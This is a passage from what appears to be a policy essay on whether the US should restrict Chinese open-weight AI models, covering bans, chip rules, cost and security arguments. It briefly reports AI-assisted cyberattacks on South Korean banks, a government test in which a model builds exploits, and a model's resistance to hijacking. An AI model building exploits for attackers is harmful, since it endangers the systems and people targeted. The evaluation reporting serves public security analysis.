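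The options that summer included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the labs. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing New York Times reporting, describes a split among American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions, citing national security. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued that open models speed up innovation and help defenders.

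Both camps had money at stake. Restrictions would have removed cheap competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft and Google sell access to them. OpenAI did not clearly belong to either camp. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that he did not support a ban, and the company later signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

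The administration backed away from restrictions and turned to making American models more competitive. In early August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the administration's plan for voluntary government reviews of advanced AI exempted lower-cost open models. Open-weight models passed half of Vercel's tokens that same month. By mid-October, the administration had still not put any lab on the Entity List over distillation.

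A listing might not have changed much. Z.ai was already on the list, under its older name Zhipu, while Vercel, an American company, was sending large amounts of work to Z.ai's GLM models, although Axios writes that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Banning cloud companies from offering the models would have affected ordinary customers more. It would also have removed the copies that American providers can monitor, but not the downloaded ones.

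Congress has considered narrower measures. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that were not yet law in mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including the four in Vercel's count, and any models substantially derived from them. An American software company that wants government customers might then avoid Chinese models in all its products.

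### The chip rule

The administration has been tougher on chips. Chinese labs could not freely import the most advanced American AI chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres outside China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, covering Chinese AI companies and other organisations under US restrictions. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

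Labs that lose this access will probably take longer to release new models, because training needs large numbers of advanced chips. They could still use chips in China, so it is hard to say how long the delays would be.

Long delays would be a serious problem on a gateway where half the traffic moves to newer models every six weeks. At that rate, a model would keep about 5% of its traffic after six months and 0.25% after a year. The real decline would probably be slower, because customers have less reason to switch if fewer good models come out, but American labs would keep releasing their own models, including some cheap ones.

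American labs are also making distillation harder. Zhou reports Anthropic's claim that new defences cut by 90% to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders can extract. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* treats the two pressures together as a grave threat to the Chinese labs. The size of that threat depends on how much of the labs' progress came from distillation, which outsiders can't easily measure.

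The rule does nothing about weights that are already public. It could also lower Vercel's open-weight share without reducing the use of open-weight models. If a lab had too few chips to serve its customers, those customers could move to an American host running the same model, and the four-lab count would no longer include their tokens.

### The case for openness

The usage figures support lower cost more than any other advantage, since customers moved most of their open-weight work to very cheap models. This cost advantage is fairly new. In September 2025, NIST found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By July 2026, AISI put the cost of a security task at $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5, based on the labs' advertised prices and tasks that both models solved every time.

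The think tank Brookings uses cost and quality to argue against a ban. It compares a ban to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices at home while Chinese makers took over markets abroad. The comparison seems reasonable for commercial use. Given the results for GLM-5.3, however, Brookings goes too far in saying that calls for restrictions come with little or no evidence of a security threat.

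Open weights also let outsiders inspect a model. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai for access, and some kinds of safety research require the weights. The benefit to Vercel's customers is limited because they use the labs' own services. CAISI warns that a test through those services could give different results from its test of the downloaded weights.

Open weights also make customers less dependent on a single supplier. A customer with a copy of the weights has a model that nobody else can change or withdraw. Most gateway customers don't hold a copy, but they can get one or find another host, which users of closed-weight models can't do.

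The argument from national or local control has the least to do with gateway figures. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Neither use adds tokens to Vercel's index. A government that sends its work to DeepSeek's servers does add tokens, without gaining any control over the model.

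### The case against openness

Misuse is the most serious objection, and token shares are almost useless for measuring it. AISI limited each run of its simulated network attack to 100 million tokens, or about $46 worth of GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised price. Vercel's gateway processes tens of trillions of tokens a month, so a thousand attackers could each make one such run and account for less than 1% of that month's total. The open-weight share could therefore fall sharply while misuse rose, or rise sharply while misuse fell.

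Attackers have reportedly already used open-weight models. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint investigation with the House committee on China, cites breaches of several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Attackers also use closed models, so one case can't show how much open weights added to the danger.

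Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same models, and add that Anthropic's limited release of its own hacking-capable model let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. An open-weight release gives attackers and defenders the model at the same time. Defenders therefore depend on closed labs developing such capabilities first, and on having enough time to fix the vulnerabilities they find before attackers get a similar model. AISI estimated in July that they had four to seven months.

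Misuse is a worse problem because released weights can't be recalled. Paying customers tend to leave an old model within months, so a flaw in it would affect less ordinary business over time, but criminals have no reason to stop using a model that still works.

Dependence on a few Chinese labs is a different kind of risk. The House Homeland Security Committee compares it with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison looks weak for models used through a gateway, because customers can switch models with a line of code and often do. Meta's share of the open-weight tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later.

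The comparison works better for companies that have built their own versions of a model. Chinese models were the basis for 70% of new adaptations on Hugging Face in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023, according to Lambert and Brand. Replacing one of these adaptations can take months, and a company may not know that a product it bought contains one. The committee's investigators, who questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, found that much of this use is hard to track. It wouldn't appear in gateway records either.

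Access to new open-weight models could also become more restricted. The committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions of its own. Customers could keep using the weights they already have, since those can't be recalled. They would miss out only on later models, but the market moves so fast that this could be a real loss within a few months.

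The committee also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that is competitive on price and performance. Customers may have more options than this finding suggests, since they could also switch to a cheap closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

Instead of a ban, Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring all models, American or Chinese, to pass safety tests before entering the market. Another article in Just Security supports common standards but expects that no current Chinese model would come close to meeting them. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggests that this expectation is too sweeping, though the model would probably fail any strict test because it will build exploits. A government could enforce a testing requirement on gateways and hosting companies, which handle all the tokens in Vercel's count, but would have much more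 trouble enforcing it on someone who already has the model files.
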